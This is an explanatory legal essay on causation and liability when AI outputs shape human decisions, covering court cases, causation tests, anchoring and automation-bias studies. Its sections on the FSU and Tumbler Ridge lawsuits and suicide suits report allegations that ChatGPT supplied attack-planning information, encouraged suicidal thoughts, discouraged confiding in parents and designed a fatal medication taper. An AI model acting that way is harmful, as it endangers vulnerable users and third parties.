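One group of cases arose from a shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, which killed two people and wounded six. The accused student has pleaded not guilty. Vandana Joshi, whose husband was one of the dead, sued OpenAI in federal court in May 2026. She alleges that the student asked ChatGPT when the student union was busiest, and that OpenAI should have built in a way to alert someone that police might need to investigate (Martin, 2026, *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*). State authorities say that ChatGPT also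 gave him information about weapons and about where and when he would find the most people. None of these allegations has been proven in court.

OpenAI told the Associated Press that ChatGPT gave "factual responses" with information widely available online and did not encourage anything illegal. If the gunman could have found the same facts with a search engine, the attack might have happened without ChatGPT, so the output may fail the but-for test. Joshi could reply that the gunman did not look elsewhere, and that a chatbot that answers follow-up questions makes planning easier. If ChatGPT did not encourage the attack, the motive was the gunman's own, which is one of the conditions for an intervening act.

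In court, OpenAI has relied on foreseeability and duty. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports the company's argument that it had no means of knowing about the plan and no legal duty to give a warning that might have stopped the attack. Joshi said publicly that OpenAI "knew this would happen" because it had happened before.

OpenAI is talking about this attack by this user, while Joshi is talking about attacks of this kind by some user. A complaint that OpenAI should have warned the police about a particular student seems to require knowledge of the particular threat. A complaint that it designed ChatGPT carelessly requires much less knowledge, just as a carmaker can foresee crashes without knowing who will crash. Joshi's case is therefore stronger on careless design than on failure to warn.

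The duty to warn is also hard to establish because, as the encyclopedia explains, the law usually imposes no liability for failing to prevent a harm, even when acting would have prevented it. The exceptions cover people with a special status, people who have undertaken to help, and people who caused the danger. A plaintiff who can show that ChatGPT's answers made an attack more dangerous could rely on the last exception.

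Joshi has also had to answer a free-speech defense (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). A survivor filed a second federal suit in August (Sutton, 2026, *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*). Florida has also filed a consumer-protection suit against OpenAI. In September a federal judge sent that suit back to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*), but the ruling was about which court should hear it, not about causation.

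The suits over the school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, raise the duty to warn more sharply. On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people there and then herself. IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026), a Chinese news report, cites the *Wall Street Journal*'s account that OpenAI had banned her account eight months earlier after she repeatedly described gun violence, and that its staff had discussed calling the police but decided against it. OpenAI could hardly claim that it knew nothing about her, but knowing that a user writes about violence falls short of knowing that she plans it.

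Victims of the Tumbler Ridge shooting and their families accuse OpenAI of negligence and of aiding and abetting the shooter. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) reports that OpenAI denies having the "special duty to warn" that a psychotherapist has when a patient seriously threatens an identifiable person. OpenAI also says that ChatGPT refused the shooter over 1,800 times in their conversations and suggested over 500 times that she seek professional help.

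Those numbers are good evidence that OpenAI took some care. They are less useful for judging causation, which depends on the answers ChatGPT did give and what she did with them. According to IT之家, OpenAI also claims that she disliked an update in autumn 2025 and that her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90%. This is more relevant to causation because it would weaken a claim that the later version led her to act, though not a claim that she had already learned something useful. OpenAI accuses the plaintiffs of quoting the conversations selectively. Both sides rely on the logs, and Judge Jacqueline Corley has refused to keep most of them sealed.

 

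### Suits over users who harmed themselves

When a chatbot user dies by suicide, the person who acted is also the person harmed. In the California case *Raine v OpenAI*, the family alleges that ChatGPT encouraged Mr Raine's suicidal thoughts, told him about methods and dissuaded him from confiding in his parents. According to Mandagere, OpenAI responded that ChatGPT had advised him more than a hundred times to consult crisis resources. OpenAI faces 33 coordinated suits in San Francisco, including one by the father of a 15-year-old, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

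A defendant in such a case can argue that the death was the user's own voluntary act. The House of Lords rejected a similar argument in *Reeves v Commissioner of Police of the Metropolis* (1999), where a prisoner killed himself in his cell after a doctor had found him to be of sound mind. The police knew he was a suicide risk and accepted that they had a duty to guard against his suicide. The Lords held that the police could not then treat the suicide as breaking the chain of causation, but halved the damages because the prisoner shared responsibility for his death.

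*Reeves* does not bind American courts, and it involved a prisoner in police custody, whereas OpenAI's users are free to leave. But under its reasoning, if a court decides that a chatbot company must take care to protect vulnerable users from suicide, the company cannot rely on the user's choice alone as a defense. Without that duty, the family's negligence claim fails before the court considers causation.

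A suit from October 2026 is closer to the example of the clerk and her score. According to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed her schedule for tapering off her anti-seizure medication, and that she died. If that is true and she followed the schedule believing it was safe, her choice was voluntary but badly informed, and the misinformation came from ChatGPT's output. OpenAI might argue that she should have asked a doctor. Under the Taskforce's approach in England, that would be a reason to reduce the damages, not to deny that the schedule was a cause.

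## Advice that was overridden

Suppose the insurer's system gives the woman's claim a score of 22 and recommends payment. The clerk suspects that the woman has been working for cash and denies the claim. The system scores another claimant's file 78 and recommends denial, but the clerk phones his old employer, learns that the wages on record belong to somebody else, and pays. The clerk would have made the same two decisions without the scores.

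As before, A is the system's output, H is the clerk's own view and D is the decision, each 1 for deny and 0 for pay. R is 1 if the clerk follows her own view and 0 if she defers to the system, so D = H when R = 1 and D = A when R = 0. In the woman's file, A = 0 and H, R and D are all 1.

| Test | Did the recommendation to pay cause the denial? | Did the override (R = 1)? |
|---|---|---|
| But-for | No. With no score, or the opposite one, she still denies the claim. | Yes. If she had deferred, she would have paid. |
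| NESS | No. H = 1 and R = 1 guarantee a denial without it. | Yes. H = 1 does not guarantee a denial by itself. |
| Halpern-Pearl, 2005 and 2015 | No | Yes |

The 2005 Halpern-Pearl definition allows hypothetical changes to the other facts, but no such change would make the recommendation to pay a cause of the denial, because in this model it can only make payment more likely. The recommendation is also not a cause under the substantial factor and material contribution tests, since it contributed nothing to the denial. Likewise, the recommendation in the other file is not a cause of the payment under any of these tests.

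An overridden output can still cause harm. Suppose the insurer requires a manager's approval for every override, and approval takes three weeks. The second claimant then gets his money three weeks late, and the score of 78 is a but-for cause of the delay.

### Reviewers who react against the output

Sometimes an output leads a reviewer to decide against it. Suppose the clerk would have skimmed the woman's file and paid the claim, but a score of 3 seems suspiciously good. The clerk therefore rereads the file, finds that the policy had lapsed and denies the claim. The log shows a recommendation to pay and a denial, as it would for an ordinary override. But the clerk's unprompted view was to pay, so A = 0, H = 0 and D = 1, a combination that none of the six cases covers. The output is both a but-for cause and a NESS cause of the denial.

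Or suppose she resents the system and denies whatever it recommends paying. Its recommendation is again a but-for cause of the denial. It also meets Wright and Puppe's practical rule, because she considered it and treated it as a reason to deny.

Neither result should worry the system's builder much, because an accurate low score is not a breach. If the clerk misreads the policy on her second look, the score helped cause a wrong denial, but she was the one who was careless.

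### Recommendations that move a decision part of the way

Suppose a judge would have sentenced a man to four years, but gives him six after seeing an AI system's recommendation of ten. The judge has departed from the recommendation by four years, but it is still a but-for cause of two of the man's six years, though not of his going to prison.

If w is the weight the judge gives the recommendation, the sentence is:

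D = H + w(A − H)

Here 6 = 4 + w(10 − 4), so w is one third. Suppose the system had the man's record wrong and should have recommended seven years. With the same weight, the judge would have given five. The recommendation therefore added two years, of which the error added one. (The weight may not stay the same in practice, since a judge might ignore a recommendation of forty years altogether.)

Psychologists call this pull "anchoring". People's estimates drift towards a number they have just considered. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 effects, finds a large average effect of about 0.8 standard deviations, though the sizes vary widely.

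Judges are also susceptible to anchoring. *The Impact of Cognitive Biases on Professionals' Decision-Making* describes an experiment in which judges set damages for a serious injury. Some first had to rule on whether the claim met a $75,000 minimum, which had no bearing on what the injury was worth. They awarded $882,000 on average, while judges who had not seen that figure awarded $1,249,000. *The debiasing paradox* cites research in which prosecutors' recommendations pulled experienced judges' sentences towards them even when the judges consciously dismissed the recommendations as partisan. It also reports that anchors have more effect when people see them as legitimate and relevant, which is probably how they would see an official risk score.

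So a judge's sincere claim to have disregarded the score is weak evidence that it had no effect. But these experiments don't measure how much a real score changed a real sentence, and the evidence from courts is mixed. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) summarises two studies. Stevenson and Doleac found that after Virginia introduced risk scores for sentencing, higher scores led to longer sentences and lower scores to shorter ones, although judges were lenient with young defendants despite their high scores and used the scores less over time. Imai and colleagues ran a randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment, a score that American judges use when deciding whether to release defendants before trial, and found that giving judges the score had little overall effect on their decisions.

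Agreement rates also don't show whether a score influenced a decision. A judge can agree with a score that had no effect, or depart from one and still impose a sentence two years longer because of it. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, reports that judges followed the Public Safety Assessment's recommendations 70% of the time. It also reports a laboratory study in which participants changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing algorithmic advice. The two figures come from different people doing different tasks, and the first measures agreement while the second measures change.

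A partial shift in someone's opinion may not change a yes-or-no decision. Suppose the clerk denies a claim only when she thinks it is more likely invalid than valid. If a score of 78 raises her estimate that a claim is invalid from 20% to 40%, she still pays it.

### False alarms that teach people to ignore a true one

A reviewer may ignore a correct warning because many earlier ones were wrong. *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection* compared an AI service with radiologists at finding bleeding in the brain on CT scans. The AI service raised a false alarm on 12.65% of scans without bleeding, against 0.17% for the radiologists. But it caught all 12 bleeds that the radiologists missed.

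Suppose a hospital takes 10,000 scans and 500 show bleeding. At the study's rates, its radiologists would miss about 5 of the 500, and the AI service would raise about 1,200 false alarms. Even if the service catches all 5 missed bleeds, a radiologist who sees no bleeding and gets an alarm is right to dismiss it more than 99% of the time. She would probably stop treating each alarm as urgent.

Suppose a radiologist has learned to ignore an AI system's alarms because many were false, and she then dismisses a true alarm and calls the scan clear. That alarm did not cause her decision, because she would have called the scan clear without it. The system's record was a cause if she would have looked again after an alarm from a more reliable system. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses a similarly structured model, in which a judge's chance of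 following a recommendation depends on how many earlier cases came with one. For false alarms, the chance would depend on how often the earlier alarms were wrong.

No single false alarm was necessary, though, because she would have distrusted the system just as much after 1,199 of them as after 1,200. So no individual false alarm is a cause under the but-for test, but all of them can be causes under NESS. A claimant can avoid this difficulty by complaining about the setting that made the system so sensitive, since a stricter setting would have prevented many of the false alarms.

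But a stricter setting might also have removed the true alarm. The claimant has to show that a reasonable system would have flagged this scan and been reliable enough for the radiologist to take the flag seriously. Many false alarms do not alone prove carelessness, because a hospital may sensibly accept them to catch a few more bleeds.

### Who answers when the system was right

If the output was right and the reviewer wrongly rejected it, the reviewer or their employer is usually the one to sue. The system's builder can still be liable if it helped cause the override.

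On 1 July 2002 a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing cargo plane collided over Überlingen, Germany, killing all 71 people aboard the two planes (FAA, *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*). The Tupolev's collision-avoidance system, which was much simpler than modern AI, had instructed its crew to climb, but an air traffic controller told them to descend, and they descended. According to MiGFlug's *The Machine That Overrules the Pilot*, the crew had trained in an aviation system where pilots had to obey the controller.

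Following the system's instruction would probably have saved them. Yet in 2012 the Court of Appeal of Barcelona held the system's manufacturers liable, partly because the pilot's manual did not make clear that the system's instructions took priority over a controller's. On that reasoning, the instruction to climb did not cause the crash, but the manual helped cause the crew to override it. A German court had earlier held Germany responsible because the country had never validly transferred control of that airspace to Switzerland, according to DW's *Germany Found Responsible for 2002 Mid-Air Collision* (2006).

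A professional who overrides a correct AI output is not necessarily negligent. Under the English *Bolam* test, doctors meet the standard of care if they follow a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts. *Bolitho*, decided in 1997, adds that the opinion must have a logical basis. According to Mills & Reeve, courts will have to ask whether it was logical to rely on or reject the AI.

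Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, argues that a system's better average accuracy does not by itself oblige a doctor to follow it. In Berz's view, a duty to use or rely on a system arises only if the institution has endorsed it and the doctor has enough information to judge its outputs in context. That seems right, since average accuracy is weak evidence of accuracy for an unusual patient. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* tested a tool on children with brittle bones. A majority of the radiologists disagreed with the AI on 86 occasions and was right on 76. A single radiologist disagreeing alone would probably be right less often, and a better tool would change the numbers.

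### Liability for not using AI

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce thinks that a professional may also be negligent for failing to use AI at all. Browne Jacobson's *Why professionals who ignore AI risk a negligence claim* recounts its three examples:

- a radiologist who doesn't use an affordable and extremely effective system for finding tumours
- an auditor who doesn't use AI to look for fraud among more transactions than people could review
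- a solicitor who doesn't advise a client to consider an AI tool for reviewing a large volume of documents

The Taskforce reasons that AI "in a professional's hands, is a tool", so the ordinary standard applies, which is whether a reasonable professional of comparable rank and specialism would have used it (quoted in Legal Futures' *Lawyers “could be negligent” for failing to use AI*). A&O Shearman takes the radiologist example to suggest that liability is likely only where the choice of tool could make a major difference to the outcome, but notes that the difference is smaller in the other examples.

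The claimant must also prove that not using AI caused the loss. This requires comparing what happened without an AI output to what would have happened with one. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) warns that this may be difficult to prove if nobody can reproduce what the system would have generated.

Suppose a system flags 90% of tumours like the patient's, but radiologists act on only half of the flags that contradict their own reading. Using the system would then have led to a diagnosis in 45% of such cases. That is below the 50% a claimant needs, so the radiologist seems to avoid liability because she might have ignored the flag.

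*Bolitho* limits that defence. A doctor had failed to attend a child who was struggling to breathe, and said that she would not have intubated him even if she had come. The claim failed because the House of Lords accepted that not intubating him would not have been negligent. If ignoring the flag would have been negligent, the radiologist cannot rely on the chance that she would have ignored it, and the relevant figure returns to 90%. The patient must still show that an earlier diagnosis would have helped.

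### How mock jurors judge people who reject AI advice

*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested how potential jurors judge a physician who overrides an AI system's advice. The study recruited about 2,000 American adults in March 2020 and analysed the answers of 1,356. Most of those excluded had failed comprehension checks. Each participant read about a physician treating a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug, 900 mg every three weeks, or a nonstandard dose of 4,500 mg. The physician accepted the recommendation or gave the other dose, and the treatment harmed the patient. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable physician could have made that decision.

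In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. They included physicians because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. A higher rating in the table means a more reasonable decision, and so less risk of liability.

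| Participants | Accepted standard advice (900 mg) | Rejected nonstandard advice (900 mg) | Accepted nonstandard advice (4,500 mg) | Rejected standard advice (4,500 mg) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults, 2020 | 5.77 | 4.55 | 5.09 | 3.87 |
| US adults, 2023 | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German adults | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |
| German physicians | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |

In 2020, a physician scored 1.22 points higher if the AI had recommended the dose they gave than if it had recommended the other dose, whether they gave 900 mg or 4,500 mg. In the newer American sample, both gaps were only 0.42 points. German adults rated a physician who gave 4,500 mg almost the same whether the AI had recommended that dose or 900 mg.

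These ratings are evidence about blame. A given dose harmed the patient whether the physician had accepted or rejected the AI's advice, so the dose's effects cannot explain the difference in ratings. Tacconelli and colleagues also told participants that causation was not in dispute and asked only whether the physician had acted reasonably. A real jury would have to decide whether the other dose would have spared the patient.

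Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a study in *NEJM AI* in which Michael Bernstein and colleagues gave more than 1,300 mock jurors two malpractice cases against radiologists. One was about a missed brain bleed and the other about a missed abnormality in the chest, and the researchers varied what they said about AI. In the brain-bleed case, just over 56% of jurors sided with the patient when the story mentioned no AI. Half did when an AI system had also missed the bleed, and nearly three quarters did when it had found the bleed.

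Jurors were more lenient toward the radiologist when they were told the AI's error rate. When the AI had also missed the bleed, the share siding with the patient fell from half to a third once jurors learned how often its "clear" results were wrong. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives that error rate as 1%. When the AI had found the bleed, the researchers told some jurors that half of its positive findings were false alarms. A radiologist who overrode the AI because of its past false alarms would want a jury to hear that figure.

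The radiologist made the same mistake throughout, and jurors decided only whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. The AI's finding is relevant to that question because it suggests the bleed was visible. It does not show that the patient would have recovered if the radiologist had seen the bleed.

*Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, a follow-up with 282 participants, used a case in which the AI always flagged the bleed and the radiologist always missed it. When the radiologist had read the scan once, with the flag already showing, 74.7% of participants sided with the patient, compared with 52.9% when the radiologist had read it first without AI and then again with the flag. According to AJMC (2026), nobody yet knows whether reading twice would also reduce liability when the AI misses the abnormality.

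A radiologist who reads a scan before and after seeing the AI's advice may look more careful, but the first reading is also evidence about causation. If the radiologist recorded "no bleeding" in the first reading, that view was not a reaction against the AI.

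## Advice approved without real review

Suppose two clerks at the insurer each receive a copy of the woman's file, with another worker's wages in her record and a score of 78. The first clerk reads the file, finds the score persuasive and denies the claim. The second clerk signs whatever the system recommends, so she denies it too. Both decisions match the system's output (D = A) and leave the same paperwork.

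The clerks would differ on other files. Suppose the system makes two obvious mistakes that afternoon. It recommends denying a valid claim because of wages dated next year, and it recommends paying a claim on a policy that lapsed three years ago.

| File | System recommends | Persuaded clerk | Rubber-stamping clerk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The woman's claim | Deny | Denies | Denies |
| Wages dated next year | Deny | Pays | Denies |
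| Lapsed policy | Pay | Denies | Pays |

Whether a clerk is rubber-stamping an AI system's recommendations depends on what she would do if they were different. An insurer could test this by slipping fifty plainly wrong recommendations into her queue. If she signs all fifty, she isn't reviewing them, even if she spends ten minutes on each. Many clerks would review only some recommendations, perhaps those on large claims, so a claimant would want to know how the clerk treated claims like his own.

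### The output, the signature and the missing review

Suppose the insurer's system can't deny a claim until a clerk signs. Let S = 1 if the clerk signs the file, V = 1 if she really reviews it, and C = 1 if a real review would catch the error. Then:

D = 1 if A = 1, S = 1, and V and C are not both 1. Otherwise D = 0.

For the rubber-stamping clerk, A = 1, S = 1 and V = 0. We can change each of these in turn.

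If the output had recommended payment, the clerk would have signed that instead, so the output is a but-for cause of the denial. The same is true when the output is compared with a correct one, provided the correct one would have recommended payment. It is less certain when the comparison is with no output, because the clerk would then have to read the file and might find her own reason to deny payment.

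The signature is a but-for cause too, since nobody loses a claim without one. But if unsigned files go to a colleague who also approves everything, the first signature would fail the but-for test, because the woman would have lost her claim an hour later anyway. It would still be a cause under the NESS test, because the colleague never had to act.

The missing review is a but-for cause of the denial only if a real review would have caught the mistake (C = 1). If another worker's name appears above the wages, anyone who reads the record will see the mistake. But if the wages appear under the woman's own insurance number, only a call to her old employer would reveal it. If careful clerks don't make that call on every file, a real review would have ended in the same denial. Skipping the review was still careless, but it didn't change the outcome, and neither did the casualty doctor's failure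 to see Mr Barnett.

When C = 1, the output, the signature and the missing review are all but-for causes. Each also has degree of responsibility 1, because nothing else has to change before it becomes decisive. These equal scores don't help a court divide the woman's £6,000 loss between the insurer and the system's builder, so it has to compare how badly each behaved. A clerk who signs every file has hardly chosen this denial, which weakens the argument that the signature was a voluntary act that broke the causal chain and made the clerk solely responsible.

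### When an investigation cuts the link

The U.S. Supreme Court case *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011) is a close parallel in American employment law. Vincent Staub was a hospital technician who also served in the Army Reserve. His supervisor, Janice Mulally, resented his military duties and asked a colleague to help "get rid of him". In January 2004 she gave him a disciplinary warning for breaking a rule that, according to Staub, did not exist. In April her boss, Michael Korenchuk, told the head of human resources, Linda Buck, that Staub had violated the warning by leaving his desk without telling a supervisor. Staub says he had left a voicemail. Buck read his personnel file and fired him.

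Buck had nothing against reservists. When Staub complained that Mulally had invented the grounds for the warning, Buck didn't ask Mulally about it. Lawyers call this a "cat's paw" case, after a fable in which a monkey flatters a cat into pulling chestnuts from a fire.

A jury awarded Staub $57,640. An appeals court overturned the verdict because Buck had looked beyond what the two supervisors told her, so she had not relied on them blindly. The Supreme Court reversed that decision. Justice Scalia wrote that a decision-maker's use of judgment does not automatically break the link between a supervisor's bias and a dismissal, since an injury can have several proximate causes. (The Court left the appeals court to decide whether the flawed jury instructions required a new trial.)

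The hospital also wanted a rule that an independent investigation always protects the employer, but Scalia rejected it. If the investigation leads to a dismissal for reasons unrelated to the supervisor's biased act, the employer is not liable. But the supervisor's report may remain a cause if the investigator takes it into account without finding that the dismissal was "entirely justified" apart from it. Buck stated in the termination notice that Staub had ignored the January warning, so her reason for firing him came from Mulally.

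Justice Alito agreed with the result but would have given employers more protection. He thought an employer effectively delegates a decision if its manager "merely rubber-stamps" someone's recommendation, but not if the manager reasonably investigates and finds too little to dispute the information. Scalia replied that an investigator who relies on facts from the biased supervisor has still let that supervisor do the fact-finding. Alito answered that a judge who believes a witness doesn't delegate the judgment to the witness.

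Scalia's point seems the more important one for AI outputs, because a clerk often gets the recommendation and the facts behind it from the same screen.

| What the clerk does after seeing the score of 78 | Does the wrong score remain a cause under the rule? |
|---|---|
| Reads the system's explanation, "undeclared wages", and signs | Yes. The explanation repeats the mistake. |
| Opens the wage record, sees the wages and signs | Yes. The system used the same wrong record. |
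| Finds a small gap in the claim form, hesitates, and lets the score settle it | Yes. The gap did not justify a denial by itself. |
| Learns from the old employer that the wages belong to someone else, then denies because the policy has lapsed | No. The reason for the denial has nothing to do with the wages. |

In the last row, the score might still be a but-for cause if the clerk would never have checked the policy without it. The rule excludes the score anyway, because the test is whether the reason for the decision depends on the tainted information. This limit seems sensible because the woman had no valid claim on a lapsed policy, and the false wages only led the clerk to discover the lapse.

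The analogy is limited because Scalia required the supervisor to have intended the dismissal, and said a foreseeable dismissal was not enough. An AI system's builder rarely wants the insurer to deny a particular valid claim. But Scalia took the intent requirement from the law of intentional wrongs, and it does not apply to negligence claims. His account of causation, which he took from general tort law, still applies.

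Mulally and Korenchuk were also the hospital's agents, and the Court declined to say whether its rule covers even a biased co-worker. The rule therefore fits a claim against the insurer, which put the score on its clerk's screen, better than a claim against an outside software company. Under the statute in *Staub*, the employer had to prove that it would have dismissed him anyway, but in an ordinary negligence claim the woman would have to prove that the insurer would otherwise have paid.

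### A tenant-screening company and a landlord's own rules

A case against a software supplier, *Connecticut Fair Housing Center v. CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions* (U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, 2026), tested the analogy. In April 2016 Carmen Arroyo asked to move to a larger apartment in her building so that her son Mikhail, who had suffered a brain injury, could live with her. The property manager, WinnResidential, checked him with CrimSAFE, a CoreLogic program that searches criminal records. The program returned "Record(s) Found".

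The leasing agent could not see what the record was. WinnResidential had hidden the details from on-site staff because it worried that they would put their leasing commissions first. The report came with instructions to verify that the records applied to the applicant. The agent skipped that step and told Arroyo that Mikhail had been turned down. WinnResidential later said that it didn't know the facts behind the finding because it trusted CoreLogic's reports.

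The record was a pending shoplifting charge in Pennsylvania, which prosecutors later withdrew. Mikhail finally moved in fourteen months after the denial.

Arroyo settled with WinnResidential but also sued CoreLogic, arguing that CrimSAFE made housing less available to Hispanic applicants. On 20 February 2026 the Second Circuit ruled for CoreLogic because the company had not proximately caused the denial. The Fair Housing Act requires a "direct relation" between the conduct and the harm, and WinnResidential's own decisions came between them. WinnResidential had chosen which offenses to search for, how far back to look, who saw the details and what to do with the result. Arroyo argued that CoreLogic could have left out charges that never led to a conviction, but the judges replied that federal law lets the company report charges less than seven years old.

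Arroyo also relied on *Staub*. The judges answered that the cat's paw theory applies when a decision-maker "does not exercise independent judgment" and acts as a mere conduit for someone else. That answer reads *Staub* narrowly, since Buck used some judgment in that case and the hospital still lost. It is also an odd description of the leasing agent, who passed on a result she could not check.

The judges' better reason was that the leasing agent was applying WinnResidential's policy. WinnResidential had told the program to look for charges like this one, and the charge was real. Mulally, by contrast, had allegedly made up the accusation that Buck relied on. (Judge Lin made a similar distinction in the *Workday* case when she said that software that merely applies an employer's criteria is like a spreadsheet.) If CrimSAFE had matched Mikhail with another man's charge, CoreLogic would have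 supplied the false information, and this reason would not have protected it.

The report was probably still a factual cause, because the agent would have had no reason to turn Mikhail down if the report had listed nothing against him. CoreLogic won on the question of legal cause.

### Suits over insurers' algorithms

Health insurers are being sued over similar approvals. UnitedHealth, the largest of the defendants, used a tool called nH Predict to estimate how long patients would need care after leaving hospital. The families of two dead patients sued in Minnesota in November 2023, alleging that the company used the tool to wrongly deny care to members of its Medicare Advantage plans, private plans within the US public insurance program for older people. UnitedHealth says its staff use the tool only as "a guide".

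InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial* describes an investigation by the health news outlet STAT, which reported that internal documents show managers set clinical staff a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the days the algorithm projected. For a projected stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. If managers applied the goal to each patient, a clinician who thought that patient needed two more days could not approve them and still meet the goal. If managers applied it to an average across many patients, clinicians would have more room, because short stays could offset long ones.

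A clinician under such a goal might read every file carefully and still follow the system's projection. A real review therefore requires both enough time to examine the file and the power to act on what the reviewer finds.

In *AI-Assisted Decision-Making and Emerging Tort Liability* (Colorado Lawyer, 2026), the personal injury lawyer Rick Wagner distinguishes a tool that assists a decision from one that substitutes for it. He thinks substitution usually happens without any written policy, when workload or performance targets make it slow or disadvantageous to disagree with the tool. His precedent is Colossus, a program that many American insurers adopted around 2000 to value injury claims. It applied fixed weights to each claim and recommended a settlement figure. Insurers called it advisory, but Wagner says litigation and regulators' investigations showed that it often anchored adjusters'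 offers. Allstate settled with regulators in several states over its use of the program.

Wagner concludes that when an organisation selects such a tool, configures it and builds it into daily work, the tool's outputs are part of the organisation's own conduct. An insurer then can't treat its staff's reliance on the tool as an independent event that breaks the chain of causation. This seems right for a claim against the insurer. A claimant would still have to show that the tool changed the decision in her own case. A goal that pushes staff toward the projected stay makes no difference to her if her clinician would have chosen the same number of days anyway.

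In February 2025 the court in the UnitedHealth suit dismissed several claims but let the plaintiffs proceed with claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith (Becker's Payer Issues, *Judge allows lawsuit over UnitedHealth Medicare Advantage AI denials to move forward*). If the plans promised that clinicians would make the decisions, the plaintiffs could prove a breach by showing that clinicians only copied the projections. To recover the cost of lost care, they would probably also have to show that a clinician who actually made the decision would have decided differently.

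On 9 March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to produce a wide range of documents, granting at least part of six of the plaintiffs' seven categories of request, according to *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case* (Becker's Payer Issues). The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota then reset the deadlines for gathering evidence and for requesting class-action status (*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, 2026). By August the parties were arguing over a new defense based on filed insurance rates. The plaintiffs object that UnitedHealth raised it more than a year after the deadline (*Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion*, 2026).

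In January 2026, *The High-Stakes Healthcare AI Battles To Watch In 2026* (Albarazi, 2026) listed similar pending suits against Cigna in California and Humana in Kentucky.

### How often reviewers accept wrong outputs

Experiments can help determine whether a real review would have caught an error. Researchers can show people outputs that the researchers know are wrong and count how many people accept them.

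In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave gave people reasoning problems and let them consult a chatbot that the researchers had set to give either the correct answer or a confident wrong one. In one experiment, 359 participants followed its correct advice 92.7% of the time and its wrong advice 79.8% of the time, according to Futurism's *Just Giving Up*. Access to the chatbot also made people more confident, even though it was wrong about half the time (Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026)).

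These were members of the public with little at stake, but professionals also accept wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms after seeing suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

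Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 physicians answer dermatology questions alone and then again after seeing an AI system's answer and its sources. Overall accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But in 48 cases the physician's first answer was right and the AI system's was wrong, and in 17 of these the physician switched to a wrong answer.

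Researchers found much lower figures in two other experiments. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged the proportion of tumour cells in tissue samples, and wrong AI advice overturned a correct judgment in 38 of 560 assessments. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin asked people to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, and compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education.

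The figures look further apart than they are, because the researchers counted different things.

| Experiment | Cases counted | Share in which people switched to or followed a wrong output |
|---|---|---|
| Shaw and Nave, 359 people | Chatbot was wrong | 79.8% |
| Chanda and colleagues, physicians | Physician was right and AI was wrong | 35.4% |
| Kahn and colleagues, public | Apparently all easier rounds with AI advice | 9.0% |
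| Kahn and colleagues, cadets | Apparently all easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% |
| *Stuck on Suggestions*, medical experts | All assessments with AI advice | 6.8% |

Kahn and colleagues chose at random whether the advice was right. Assuming it was wrong in about half the rounds, the public followed roughly 18% of the wrong advice they received, and the cadets followed roughly 8%. The cadets may have done better because of their training, but they also scored higher in the practice rounds and took the test three years later, when AI was more familiar.

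People's tasks and incentives also matter. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four that did not used experts doing tasks that fitted their work, while five of the nine that did used online workers with no stake in the task. In an experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2,784 people were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion when correcting it took extra work. A clerk who can accept a denial with one click but must write a paragraph to reject it faces the same kind of obstacle.

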